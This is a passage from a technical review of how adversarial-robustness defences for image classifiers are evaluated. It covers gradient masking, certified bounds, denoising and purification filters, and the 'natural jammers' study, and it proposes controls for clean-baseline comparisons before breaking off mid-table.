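| CIFAR-100, no front ends | 69% | 5% | – | – |
| CIFAR-100, with front ends | 66% | 67% | 40% | 8% |
| ImageNet, no front ends | 69% | 0% | – | – |
| ImageNet, with front ends | 70% | 68% | 42% | 0% |

The AutoAttack column combines Square with gradient attacks that average over the ensemble's randomness. Under these attacks, the strongest ensembles were 74% accurate on CIFAR-10, 54% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on ImageNet. The adaptive attack lowered their accuracy to 5%, 3% and 0%. RobustBench, a public ranking of models by accuracy under AutoAttack, listed best scores of 66.6%, 36.9% and 59.6% for models trained without extra data. The comparison with RobustBench is rough, because Boytsov and colleagues tested only 500 CIFAR or 200 ImageNet images and RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models.

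The ensembles weaken the evaluation in two ways. Their front ends mask the gradient, and the random choice of model disrupts black-box attacks, which rely on small differences between successive outputs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Square attack therefore rose from 1% for a single defended ResNet-18 to 74% for the ensemble. An ensemble without front ends still had 76% accuracy under Square, but only 2% under standard PGD.

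The gap widened when the researchers started from adversarially trained classifiers. One CIFAR-10 ensemble had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 18.2% when the researchers computed the perturbations on the classifiers without their front ends. In another test, a single defended model's accuracy stayed above zero at the largest possible perturbation budget, so the gradient attack also failed the unlimited-budget check.

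For the CIFAR-100 ensemble, we have all four accuracies: A is 69%, B is 66%, C is 5% and D is 67% under standard PGD. D is one point above B, but that is a difference of about five images, and each figure has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points. Even if a much larger sample confirmed the difference, it wouldn't show that the defence had removed a harmful pattern from natural images. The front ends returned almost the same images they received, and the adaptive attack showed that harmful perturbations were still possible.

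### A training run that looks better by accident

Gradient masking can also appear by chance in TRADES, the form of adversarial training that keeps a network's outputs similar on clean and perturbed images. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 several times with the same settings but different random seeds. Two of the runs gave these results:

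| Test images | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, ten steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square, black-box | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

The unstable network has higher accuracy than the regular network on clean inputs and under PGD, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is only about half the regular network's. Square also does far better than PGD against the unstable network, as we'd expect if that network is masking its gradients.

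With a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, the fault appeared in all ten runs when the weight on keeping outputs similar was 1, in seven of ten when the weight was 3, and in none when it was 6. Choosing a network by its PGD score could favour networks with the fault, because unstable runs tend to score higher.

During one unstable run, the network was briefly more accurate on attacked training images than on the clean ones. Li and colleagues compare this with the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found, but don't think the network learned a specific pattern. They attribute the gain to overfitting, which left gradient attacks barely able to change the network's outputs.

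Label leaking is an unlikely explanation because TRADES computes its training perturbations without using the true label. It maximises the difference between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. If the network misclassifies the clean image, moving away from its original output can mean moving away from a wrong answer, which might explain some of the corrections. The researchers report no direct test of this.

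When they replaced the training attack with ordinary PGD, which uses the true label, the overestimation disappeared but clean accuracy fell to about 50%. As a milder remedy, they added random noise to the images in the next ten training batches whenever a measure of convergence showed that the attack was converging poorly. On average, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% in the unstable runs to 20.0%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 27.6% to 24.5% and clean accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.9%. The unstable networks therefore scored higher on clean images and under PGD but were less robust.

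### Recent reports of gains

Su and Balogh's evaluation of CLIP is unusual in reporting both all four accuracies and a large gain on attacked images. That gain disappeared under their stronger adaptive attack.

Many other recent defences recover some of the accuracy lost to an attack without exceeding the clean baseline. *Trans-defense* (2025) tested an image denoiser on MNIST digits. A ResNet34's accuracy was 99.10% on clean images (A), 9.67% under PGD (C) and 98.37% under PGD with the denoiser (D). *Evasion Attacks* (2026), also on MNIST, tested a defence that reduces the number of brightness levels. Accuracy was 98.63% on clean images (A), 32.47% under attack (C) and 46.56% under attack with the defence (D). Both papers compare D with A rather than with B.

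The choice of test inputs can make it impossible to see a defence improve accuracy on clean inputs. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purification on web-shop pages and on questions about text in images. It reports the loss of accuracy on clean inputs as A − B, where A is accuracy without the defence and B is accuracy with it. For its final attack tests, however, it used only web-shop pages that the undefended model had answered correctly when clean, so A is 100% on those pages and no defence can exceed it.

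Two evaluations of backdoor defences report higher scores on clean inputs. The choice of baseline is especially important here because an attacker has tampered with a backdoored model's training before anyone tests it on clean inputs.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) repaired models that describe images in words. In one test, a caption-quality score rose from 124.71 to 126.95 after the repair, compared with 125.23 for the clean baseline. The paper describes caption quality as preserved rather than improved. In another, clean classification accuracy rose from 70.70% to 70.90%, which the paper calls no measurable change.

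The defence in *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) corrupts words in suspicious text before a language model classifies it. For one model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, accuracy on clean inputs rose as the defence flagged more inputs. *Unmasking Backdoors* calls this surprising and suggests that the corruption suppresses the backdoor and pushes poisoned predictions towards the correct class. That explains gains on poisoned inputs more directly than gains on clean ones. Some clean sentences may have partly activated the backdoor, but in that case the defence would have corrected a fault that the attacker put into the model, and the gain would not show that the original text contained harmful noise.

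*A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) tested defences on recordings altered to hide the speaker's identity. Defences with no information about the attack weakened its effect on speaker recognition but could not restore the original speech. For one attack, all of these defences increased the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong.

### Failed attacks and certified bounds

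A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is fragile. When Pintor and colleagues tested six more image classifiers with AutoPGD, accuracy under attack ranged from 47% to 90%. For every model, the attack failed on some images even with no limit on the perturbation, so they judged all six evaluations unreliable. They didn't repair the attacks, and the models' true robust accuracies could be close to the measured figures or far below them.

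*Keep It Real* (2025) shows that similar defences can perform differently under stronger attacks. It tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One lost its apparent robustness when attacks got around its masked gradients. Two others, which produced more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy. Attacks using those two models' true gradients were usually the strongest or nearly so. This suggests their gradients weren't masked, though a better attack might still succeed.

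A certified bound avoids this uncertainty. It is a proof that, for a particular input, no perturbation within the budget can make the model's prediction wrong. The share of test inputs with such a proof is the certified accuracy, a lower bound on robust accuracy on those inputs:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under a particular attack}$$

The two bounds can be very far apart. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) studied PatchCleanser, which protects against an attacker who can replace a small patch of an image. The defence covers different parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one mask hides the patch wherever it is. It certifies an image if the classifier gives the correct label under every mask and every pair of masks. The paper compared the original defence with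 a version whose classifier had also trained on masked images. The patches in this comparison covered 2.4% of each traffic-sign photograph.

| Classifier and training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under one patch attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wide CNN, ordinary | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Wide CNN, with masked images | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, with masked images | 60.0% | 85.7% |

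The attack targeted the undefended model, so the right-hand column may greatly overstate robustness. Accuracy under attack rose by 8.1 and 11.1 points, while certified accuracy rose by 51.8 and 55.2. For the ordinary wide CNN, robust accuracy could be anywhere between 1.7% and 72.8%. Ordinary classifiers often misclassify masked images, and the proof then fails even if no patch would cause an error, so an attacker may be unable to fool the defence on some of the other 98.3% of images.

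Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but note that most methods of proof require specially designed networks. The proofs also usually cover only the inputs tested and don't guarantee anything about new ones.

A gain in certified accuracy would be stronger evidence of robustness than a gain under PGD, but it wouldn't show that the defence improves predictions on natural images. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, but it can rise while clean accuracy falls. With masked-image training, PatchCleanser's clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points for the wide CNN and 2.4 points for the ResNet-50, while the share of images with a robustness proof rose by more than 50 points.

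## What defences and filters do to unmodified inputs

If a defence removes something harmful from natural images, accuracy on unmodified images should be higher with the defence than without it. The test has to include images that the undefended classifier gets wrong, because a defence can correct only those.

### Denoising inside a network

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compared a network's feature maps for clean and attacked images. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one internal channel responds at each position. The strong responses lay mostly on the object in clean images, but in attacked images they also appeared in irrelevant parts of the picture and looked like noise.

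To suppress this noise, the researchers added four denoising blocks to a ResNet-152. In the best version, each block replaces the features xᵢ at position i with a weighted average of the features at all positions:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{\mathcal C(x)}\sum_j f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

The weight f is larger when the features at the two positions are more alike, and C(x) scales the weights so that they add up to one. Averaging can also blur useful signals, so the block passes the averaged features through a small trainable layer and adds the output to the original features.

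Xie and colleagues trained the networks without attacks and tested them on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The unchanged network classified 78.91% of them correctly.

| Network trained on unmodified images | Change from 78.91% |
|---|---|
| Same network, second and third training runs | +0.05 and −0.04 |
| Four extra standard blocks | +0.13 |
| Four denoising blocks without the averaging step | +0.15 |
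| Four denoising blocks, median filter | −0.12 |
| Four denoising blocks, weighted average over all positions | +0.17 |

The network with denoising blocks scored 79.08% on clean images. Blocks that did no averaging raised accuracy almost as much, so the denoising itself added only 0.02 points, or about ten photographs. Xie and colleagues call these differences insignificant. They also say that feature noise appears only when a network classifies attacked images. If so, clean images have no feature noise for a defence to remove. Denoising blocks raised accuracy by 0.7 points in a smaller network, ResNet-50, but a smaller network also has more to gain from extra layers.

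In an adversarially trained ResNet-152, by contrast, the denoising blocks raised clean accuracy from 62.32% to 65.30% and accuracy under ten-step PGD from 52.5% to 55.7%. Denoising therefore improved clean accuracy only relative to the adversarially trained baseline. The undefended network scored 78.91% on clean images, 13.6 points higher than the adversarially trained network with denoising blocks.

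The gain of three points probably comes from training. These networks trained only on attacked images, which produce noisy feature maps, and blocks that reduce this noise may have made training easier. If the blocks removed something harmful from ordinary photographs, we would expect them to also help the normally trained ResNet-152, since it classified the same photographs.

### Processing the image before classification

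Some evaluations of input-processing defences can't show an accuracy gain on unmodified images because of how the researchers chose the images. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence that replaces about 100 pixels, mostly in the background, with random neighbours and then smooths the image. An undefended ResNet-50 correctly classified 76% of the 1,000 ImageNet photographs the researchers selected. They tested the defence only on photographs that the classifier got right, so accuracy without the defence was 100% and the defence could not improve it. With the defence, accuracy on the unmodified photographs was 98.3% for a single run and 98.9% for a majority vote over ten runs. JPEG compression alone gave 96.1%.

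Out of every 1,000 photographs, the classifier labels 760 correctly without the defence. A score of 98.9% on those 760 means that pixel deflection caused about eight new errors. The score excludes the 240 photographs that the classifier had already mislabelled. If pixel deflection had corrected nine of them, overall clean accuracy would have risen, but the published figure would still have shown a loss.

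In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran several defences, mostly with a ResNet-152, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, including misclassified ones.

| Defence | Accuracy on unmodified images |
|---|---|
| None | 78.9% |
| JPEG compression | 75.1% |
| Feature distillation, a modified form of JPEG | 75.1% |
| Pixel deflection | 74.9% |
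| Wavelet denoising and super-resolution | 74.2% |
| Trained purifier network | 74.1% |
| Niu and colleagues' own compression method | 70.0% |
| Adversarial training | 45.4% |

Every defence lowered accuracy on unmodified inputs. Pixel deflection introduced 40 more errors than it corrected, so excluding photographs that were already misclassified without it had not hidden a gain, at least for this classifier.

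The adversarially trained network in the table shows a small version of the anomaly. Its accuracy was 46.8% under a momentum-based attack at 1/255, compared with 45.4% on clean images. Raising the budget to 8/255 changed its accuracy under attack by less than a percentage point, which suggests that the perturbations came from another model. The undefended network classified 78.9% of the same photographs correctly. Without that comparison, an evaluator might think the attacks had revealed a hidden benefit.

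Another experiment by Niu and colleagues helps explain why these defences reduce accuracy. Since they had the original and perturbed versions of each image, they could delete parts of the perturbation without changing the photograph. Deleting a random 80% of an FGSM perturbation at 8/255 raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%. Deleting only its fine detail, or only its coarse structure, did not help enough either. A real defence can't distinguish the perturbation from the photograph, so it has to alter the photograph substantially to remove nearly all of the perturbation.

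In *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression*, Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2021) tested four defences based on autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. The defences were a denoising autoencoder, a compressing one, and two combinations of denoising and compression. All four lowered accuracy on unmodified images for both datasets with results in the table.

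| Test set | No defence | Denoising | Compression | Range over all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.44% | 88.59% | 84.66% | 83.3% to 88.59% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.06% | 83.57% | 87.78% | 83.57% to 87.78% |

Compressing Fashion-MNIST images probably removed useful information. Mahfuz and colleagues trained a new classifier on the compressed images, and it still scored 3.3 points below the original. That loss can't be due to the compressed images looking unlike the training images, which can also make a classifier do badly.

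### JPEG compression, DRIFT and DiffPure

The more recent *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) aims to avoid the loss by learning its own filters. It puts four small filters in front of a frozen classifier and uses one, chosen at random, for each prediction. Training rewards correct predictions on clean and attacked images and pushes the filters' gradients in different directions, so that a perturbation computed through one filter should work less well through another.

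These are the clean accuracies from the comparison with other defences on ImageNet. DeiT-S and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers, and a lower JPEG quality means stronger compression.

| Defence | ResNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | DeiT-S | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 62.96% | 78.31% | 82.54% | 77.25% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 44.97% | 76.72% | 80.95% | 74.07% |
| DiffPure | 67.79% | – | 73.63% | – |
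| DRIFT | 84.66% | 80.96% | 82.42% | 80.48% |

Guesmi and Shafique write that DRIFT preserves baseline performance, but the comparison gives accuracy for every defence and not for the undefended model. Many of the percentages match whole numbers of images out of 189 (84.66%, for example, is 160 out of 189). If the test set had only 189 images, the standard error of the 84.66% figure is about 2.6 points, so a change of a few points would be hard to detect.

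Even a clear gain for DRIFT might come partly or wholly from extra training, because its filters were trained with true labels on part of ImageNet's validation set. A further control, using filters of the same size trained only for clean accuracy, would be needed to show how much of the gain came from the defence.

Stronger JPEG compression discards more fine detail. Compared with weaker compression, it lowered accuracy on unmodified images for all four classifiers, by 1.6 points on two of them and by 18 points on ResNet-v2. If the discarded detail did more harm than good, accuracy should have risen.

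With quality-50 JPEG compression, ResNet-v2 was 44.97% accurate on clean images but 65.61% accurate under FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction. *DRIFT* does not explain this anomaly. Of the other three classifiers, DeiT-S gained half a point under FAB and two lost accuracy. JPEG compression changes a photograph in the same way whichever classifier follows, so the cause is probably ResNet-v2 or its evaluation rather than the photographs. Under an adaptive PGD attack, all four classifiers had 0% accuracy with this defence.

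DRIFT did better under adaptive attacks, but its robustness is also uncertain. On ViT-B/16 at 4/255, its accuracy fell from 57.62% to 38.57% when the attack averaged gradients over 20 random draws instead of five, and more draws might lower it further.

DiffPure, a widely used form of diffusion purification, adds random noise to mask the perturbation. The noise also masks fine detail in the photograph, which the diffusion model then replaces with plausible detail. With DiffPure, ResNet-v2 scored 67.79% on clean images, 17 points below its score with DRIFT, and DeiT-S scored 73.63%, nine points below. The classifiers were the same, so DiffPure lowered their accuracy by at least those amounts.

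Guesmi and Shafique also re-evaluated DiffPure with attacks that average over its randomness. On ResNet-v2, accuracy under PGD was 65.43% when the attack ignored the defence and 36.43% when it averaged over the randomness. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 67.01% and 40.93%. The researchers didn't have enough memory to compute gradients through the whole diffusion process, so a complete attack might lower accuracy further. AutoAttack is usually stronger than PGD but left accuracy higher here, which is another sign that the attacks missed harmful perturbations. DiffPure lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs, and a better attack removes much of the robustness it seemed to offer in return.

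### How much adversarial training corrects and breaks

Zhang and colleagues compared 17 adversarially trained networks with standard networks of the same architecture on ImageNet's validation photographs. Each of the 17 misclassified more photographs that its standard counterpart got right than it corrected. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 with three ℓ2 budgets. The standard ResNet-50 classified 76.15% of the photographs correctly.

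| Training budget | Corrected | Broken | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,317 | 3,803 | 73.2% |
| 1 | 2,140 | 5,002 | 70.4% |
| 3 | 1,807 | 8,463 | 62.8% |

Training with a larger budget corrected fewer of the standard network's errors and more than doubled the number of new ones. A larger budget should suppress more fragile features, which might correct more photographs if those features caused many of the standard network's errors. But the larger budget also made the network worse in general, so it may have stopped correcting some photographs that had no misleading pattern. The results still agree with the prediction that removing useful features lowers accuracy.

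Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tried leaving some fragile features in place. A person or a trained network first marks the parts of each image that matter for its class. During adversarial training, the attack may then change only the unmarked pixels:

$$\delta' = \delta\cdot(1 - M)$$

where M is 1 for marked pixels and 0 elsewhere. The network can therefore learn fragile details of, say, a bird's plumage but not of the branch behind it.

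Redgrave and Czajka report that using masks to protect some pixels from the training attack raised clean accuracy while keeping the networks highly robust. We would expect this if the object's fragile features are useful. However, an attack that can change fewer pixels is also weaker, and training on weaker attacks generally reduces clean accuracy less. Repeating the training with masks of the same size in random places would show how much of the improvement depends on which pixels are protected.

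### Natural jammers

An average loss of accuracy can hide real corrections. The study by Zhang and colleagues is the most direct attempt to find harmful patterns in unmodified photographs. They sort the 50,000 photographs into four groups, according to whether the standard network, the ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 1, both or neither is right. The ResNet-50 is right on 2,140 photographs that the standard network gets wrong. They attribute these corrections to natural jammers, non-robust signals that had misled the standard network.

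| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard network right** | Common: 33,071 | Spurious: 5,002 |
| **Standard network wrong** | Jammed: 2,140 | Uninformative: 9,787 |

The sorting shows only that two networks with different training disagreed. It doesn't show that something interfered with the standard network, as "jammed" suggests, or that the standard network was right for a bad reason, as "spurious" suggests. Someone without the true labels couldn't tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. When exactly one of the networks is right, it is the standard one more than twice as often as the other.

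To look for a cause, Zhang and colleagues applied a low-pass filter, which treats an image as a sum of waves and removes the shortest ones. At a radius of 50, their filter removes every wave shorter than about four and a half pixels from an image 224 pixels wide. The standard network then classified 31.8% of the jammed photographs correctly, up from none, but its accuracy on the common photographs fell from 100% to 85.1%.

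The filter corrected errors on about 680 jammed photographs but introduced errors on about 4,930 common ones, a net loss of roughly 4,250. The percentage change was larger in the jammed group, at 31.8%, but the common group is 15 times the size.

The total also depends on the other two groups, for which Zhang and colleagues give no figures at this setting. The standard network got every spurious photograph right before filtering, so that group can only add to the loss. At a radius of 30, which removes more detail, accuracy on the spurious photographs fell to 23.7%, a loss of about 3,820 photographs. The network got every uninformative photograph wrong before filtering, so that group can only reduce the loss.

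To keep clean accuracy from falling, the filter would have to correct at least 43% of the uninformative photographs, and more if it broke any spurious ones. That seems unlikely, since both networks got the uninformative photographs wrong and they are probably harder than the jammed ones. Even if the filter corrected them at the jammed group's rate of 31.8%, it would break about 1,140 more photographs than it corrected, before counting any spurious ones, and clean accuracy would fall by at least 2.3 points.

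A filter that acted only on jammed photographs would raise accuracy by about 1.4 points at this setting. But the researchers identified the jammed photographs by comparing predictions with true labels, which a defence can't do.

### Selection effects in a set of errors

We also need a comparison before treating the 31.8% recovery as evidence of jamming. The jammed group consists of photographs that the standard network misclassified, so its accuracy on them starts at 0% and any change to the photographs can only raise it. This selection also means that accuracy on the common and spurious groups can only fall.

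Suppose a standard network always gets 7,000 of 10,000 photographs right and always gets 2,000 wrong. The other 1,000 are so close to the decision boundary that, after any slight change to the image, the network has an even chance of being right. It gets half of these borderline photographs right in their original form, so it makes 2,500 errors in total. Suppose a robust network correctly classifies 900 of the photographs that the standard network got wrong, of which 450 are borderline and 450 are among the 2,000 it always gets wrong. These 900 photographs form the jammed group.

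Shifting every photograph by one pixel corrects half of the 450 borderline cases in the jammed group, which raises accuracy on that group from 0% to 25%. Overall accuracy stays at 75% because, of the 1,000 borderline photographs, 250 go from wrong to right, including 225 in the jammed group, and 250 go from right to wrong. The example requires no misleading pattern, and the shift removes only a strip at the edge of each photograph.

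Zhang and colleagues' formal test for jammed images makes this problem worse. It counts a misclassified image as jammed if at least one transformation from an allowed set, such as a filter or a crop, corrects the prediction. With enough transformations in the set, most borderline errors would count as jammed. A defence, by contrast, has to use a transformation chosen in advance, even though it makes some correct predictions wrong.

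Zooming in on the centre of each photograph also raised accuracy on the jammed group. Accuracy recovered in the same way with six methods of resizing the image, and with a 2% border painted over instead of cropped. The resizing method therefore didn't cause the recovery, but a borderline prediction could flip under any of these changes.

The spurious and common groups both start at 100% accuracy, so comparing them avoids the problem of different starting points. During zooming, accuracy fell on the spurious group and stayed fairly stable on the common group. The standard network may rely more on fragile cues for spurious photographs. The same pattern would also appear if those photographs were closer to the decision boundary, which is plausible because another network had already misclassified them.

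The confidence figures give some information about closeness to the boundary. On jammed photographs, the standard ResNet-50 assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 0.517, compared with 0.661 for its right answers on spurious photographs. A probability of 0.517 doesn't look like a near tie between two classes, but because it is an average, the true class could still be a close second in many cases. The study doesn't report the probability of the true class, which would show how close it was.

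Zhang and colleagues note that the robust network was less confident (0.464) than the standard network on the jammed photographs. They see this as consistent with a fragile cue overwhelming the visible content in the standard network. However, with a training budget of 0.5, the two networks were almost equally confident, at 0.511 and 0.509. For the vision transformers, the robust network was more confident.

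Two missing controls would address the selection effect more directly. One is to replace the robust network with a second standard network, trained from a different random start, which would also be right on some of the first network's errors. If the filter corrected about 32% of those as well, the recovery would not be due to robust training. The other is a change that removes no fine detail, such as added noise, adjusted to cause as many common photographs to be misclassified as the filter does. The filter would have to correct clearly more jammed photographs than the noise did to support the claim that the detail itself was misleading.

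### Moving the fine detail to another photograph

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether a jammed photograph's fine detail would mislead the network in another picture. Their grafting test combines the coarse structure of a common photograph with the fine detail of a jammed one:

$$h = \mathrm{low}(c) + \left(j - \mathrm{low}(j)\right)$$

Here c is the common photograph, j is the jammed one, and "low" is the low-pass filter with a radius of 50, so the bracket contains only the fine detail of j. The test measures how often the network gives the hybrid the same wrong label it gave the jammed photograph.

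This happened for only 0.17% of random pairs, close to the 0.1% expected by chance with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When the researchers took apart and reassembled a jammed photograph from its own waves, the prediction stayed the same in 99.9% of cases, so the procedure itself did little damage. They conclude that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the structure of its own photograph, and call this "spectral-spatial locking".

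The graft shows that the fine detail doesn't cause errors in every picture it is added to, which counts against the idea that a defence removes harmful noise from natural images. The stronger claim about locking doesn't follow, because the test used host images whose classification is hard to change. Both networks classify the common photographs correctly, so many of them are probably far from the decision boundary.

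Fine detail that tips a photograph of a wolf into the class "husky" could raise the "husky" score of a teapot photograph by just as much without changing the prediction. The effect would then transfer between photographs but be too weak to show up in the count. Grafting the detail onto other photographs of wolves, or measuring the change in the "husky" score, would distinguish this possibility from locking. Fine detail from correctly classified photographs would also be a useful comparison, since it might fail to transfer its label just as often.

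### What a 2% crop changes

When the researchers cropped 2% from the edges of every photograph and resized the rest, the membership of the jammed group changed but its size hardly did. In a run that tracked individual photographs, 738 left the group and 873 entered:

$$2{,}140 - 738 + 873 = 2{,}275$$

In the main evaluation, 2,289 photographs were vulnerable. Crops of up to 8% further changed which photographs were vulnerable, but the total never exceeded 2,291. Zhang and colleagues call this the "substitution paradox" and infer that small changes alter which photographs are vulnerable without reducing overall vulnerability. They found similar turnover with mild filtering and on six other datasets.

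The 738 photographs that left the jammed group aren't all corrections, because a photograph leaves if the standard network becomes right or if the robust network becomes wrong. Similarly, some of the 873 that entered may have done so because the robust network became right while the standard network stayed wrong. The study doesn't report how many changes were of each kind, so we can't calculate the crop's effect on clean accuracy from these numbers.

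The result is also less paradoxical than its name suggests. A photograph cropped by 2% is still an ordinary photograph, like one taken from slightly closer. So we'd expect each network to be about as accurate on the cropped set as on the original, and the two networks to disagree about as often. If the group stays the same size while borderline photographs move in and out, nearly as many must enter as leave. This would be true of almost any group of borderline errors, with or without natural jammers.

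Comparisons between networks suggest that the errors depend on the model as much as on the photograph. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between two jammed groups as the number of photographs in both divided by the number in either. Across architectures, the overlap was typically below 0.15, so two groups of equal size would share at most about a quarter of their photographs. The overlap was 0.40 to 0.47 when they kept the architecture and changed only the robust network's training budget, but both of those groups came from the same standard network's errors.

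If a photograph contained harmful noise, we'd expect it to mislead most networks that rely on fine detail. Zhang and colleagues conclude that jamming comes from the relation between a model and its data, not from defects in particular images. This therefore supports only part of the inference from scores under attack. Some errors on clean photographs may involve fragile patterns, but a defence that corrects those errors hasn't necessarily cleaned the input. In these tests, filters and robust training caused more errors than they corrected.

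### Noisy or shifted test data

A filter may improve accuracy when the input is noisy. White noise has the same average power at every frequency. The low-pass filter with a radius of 50 keeps only about 16% of the frequencies in a 224-pixel image, so it would remove about 84% of the noise's power. It would also remove fine detail that helps the classifier, as it did on clean photographs. The filter raises accuracy when removing the noise corrects more predictions than removing the detail makes wrong.

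Defences can have opposite effects on clean and degraded images. In the biomedical study by Mouton and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unmodified images but usually raised it on corrupted ones. But Xing and colleagues found that adding random noise to uncorrupted satellite images raised CLIP's accuracy by more than ten points.

In both cases, the gain depends on the kind of data as well as the defence. A hospital whose scanner produces noisy images could use such a defence even though it lowers accuracy on clean scans. To estimate the benefit, the hospital would have to measure A and B on images from that scanner, since accuracy on attacked clean scans would reveal little about the scanner's noise.

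## How to test the explanation against clean baselines

When a defended classifier scores higher on attacked images than on clean ones, at least six explanations are possible. The defence may have removed useless noise from the photographs, or cues that misled the classifier. The attack may have added information about the label, or it may have failed. Borderline predictions may have flipped, as some would after any small change, or the gain may be due to chance. Telling these apart requires several controls that published evaluations rarely combine. The design below is a new proposal based on the results of those evaluations.

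### Four results for every image

The evaluator starts with natural images that played no part in training the classifier or designing the defence, and keeps those the classifier gets wrong. For each image, the evaluator records whether the prediction is right in each of the four conditions, A to D, then counts the corrected and broken images in each comparison. If an image misclassified under A is classified correctly under B, the defence has corrected an ordinary error. If it is still misclassified under B and is classified correctly only under D, the correction depended on the attack.

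Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, show how much this distinction matters. They studied defences that average CLIP's internal representation f over several noisy copies of an image, giving f̄, and then move f towards that average or past it:

$$f' = f + \alpha\,(\bar f - f)$$

Without a defense, CLIP correctly classified an average of 66.5% of clean images across 12 datasets. The researchers attacked every image with PGD, using the true label, and then applied the correction. With α at 2.4, accuracy reached 73.5% at an attack budget of 1/255 and 85.3% at 16/255. At its peak, the correction fixed about two thirds of the images that CLIP had misclassified. When the researchers applied it to the same images without attacking them first, it fixed almost none.

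Those settings were extreme. With the published settings of DefendCLIP, one of these defences, the effect inflated accuracy by 3.7 points at 1/255, 4.5 at 4/255, 2.3 at 8/255 and 0.5 at 16/255. These increases are still large enough to change a comparison between defences.

Malik and colleagues recommend attacking only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly. That suits a security test, since an attacker has no reason to attack an image that is already misclassified, but it would hide the corrections that need explaining here. When they rescored their results, they counted only images that CLIP had originally classified correctly, so accuracy couldn't exceed 66.5% whatever the defence did. The proposed experiment attacks every image and reports separate results for those CLIP originally classified correctly and those it misclassified.

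If the defence is randomised, the evaluator should run it with several random seeds on the same images and report the average and spread of B and D. Xing and colleagues, for example, ran test-time defences three times. Ten or more runs would also show which images are borderline, with predictions that are right in about half the runs, so that a correction in any one run means little.

### Controls on the attack

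The first control replaces the attack with random noise, made by shuffling the perturbation's values among the pixels. Shuffling destroys the pattern but keeps the size the same under the usual norms. If the shuffled version raises accuracy as much as the original, the gain doesn't come from label information. This control would have shown that noise caused the gain in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed network.

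Another control is to compute the perturbation without the true label. The model's own prediction is an imperfect substitute, because pushing a misclassified image away from a wrong answer may correct the error. A random label is better, as in He and colleagues' test of collapsed networks. If the defended model predicts the random labels much more often than chance, it is recovering them from the perturbations.

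Su and Balogh ran a related test on six datasets, using 4,000 test images from each. When they limited the attack's access to the true labels, their defence's accuracy fell and no longer exceeded clean accuracy. A larger perturbation budget raised it. Without the labels, the defence still did about as well as competing methods or better. Label information therefore seems to explain why accuracy exceeded the clean baseline, but not all of the accuracy the defence recovered.

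Perturbations computed on another model help to detect a failed attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend using a model as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same classifier without its defence. If these transferred perturbations succeed more often than those computed on the full defended model, D is too high. The evaluator should also run an adaptive attack. Malik and colleagues computed all their attacks on undefended CLIP, so ruling out label leakage doesn't show how their defence would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

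The last control on the attack repeats the experiment with a classifier trained on shuffled labels, which performs at chance on clean test images. If D is well above chance and B is at chance, the extra accuracy came from the attack. If B is also above chance, the defence itself is supplying information about the classes, as a purifier trained on true labels might.

### Controls on the defence

Even a gain on clean images doesn't show that the removed content was harmful. The evaluator should compare the defence with a filter of equal strength that changes something else. If the defence removes fine detail, the control could remove a random selection of the image's spatial frequencies, both low and high.

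One way to match the control's strength to the defence's is to adjust the control until it breaks as many correct predictions as the defence does. Suppose each breaks 40 predictions out of 1,000. If the defence corrects 70 errors and the control corrects 38, fine detail probably contributed to those errors. If the defence corrects only 41 to the control's 38, the result looks like borderline predictions flipping.

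The evaluator also needs to choose the filter on different images from those used to test it. If someone tries 20 filters that have no real effect, and the measured changes in accuracy have independent errors with a standard error of one point, the best filter will appear to raise accuracy by about 1.9 points on average. Malik and colleagues fitted the strength of their correction on Caltech256, which is also one of their 12 test datasets. They fitted only two coefficients, so the overlap probably had little effect on the 12-dataset average, but a claim about a very small gain would need separate data for fitting and testing.

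### What each explanation predicts

In the table, a dash means that the explanation makes no clear prediction. "Control filter" means the filter of equal strength.

| Measurement | Useless noise removed | Misleading cues removed | Label information added | Attack failure | Borderline flips | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B − A on new images | Positive | Positive | – | – | Near zero | Sign varies |
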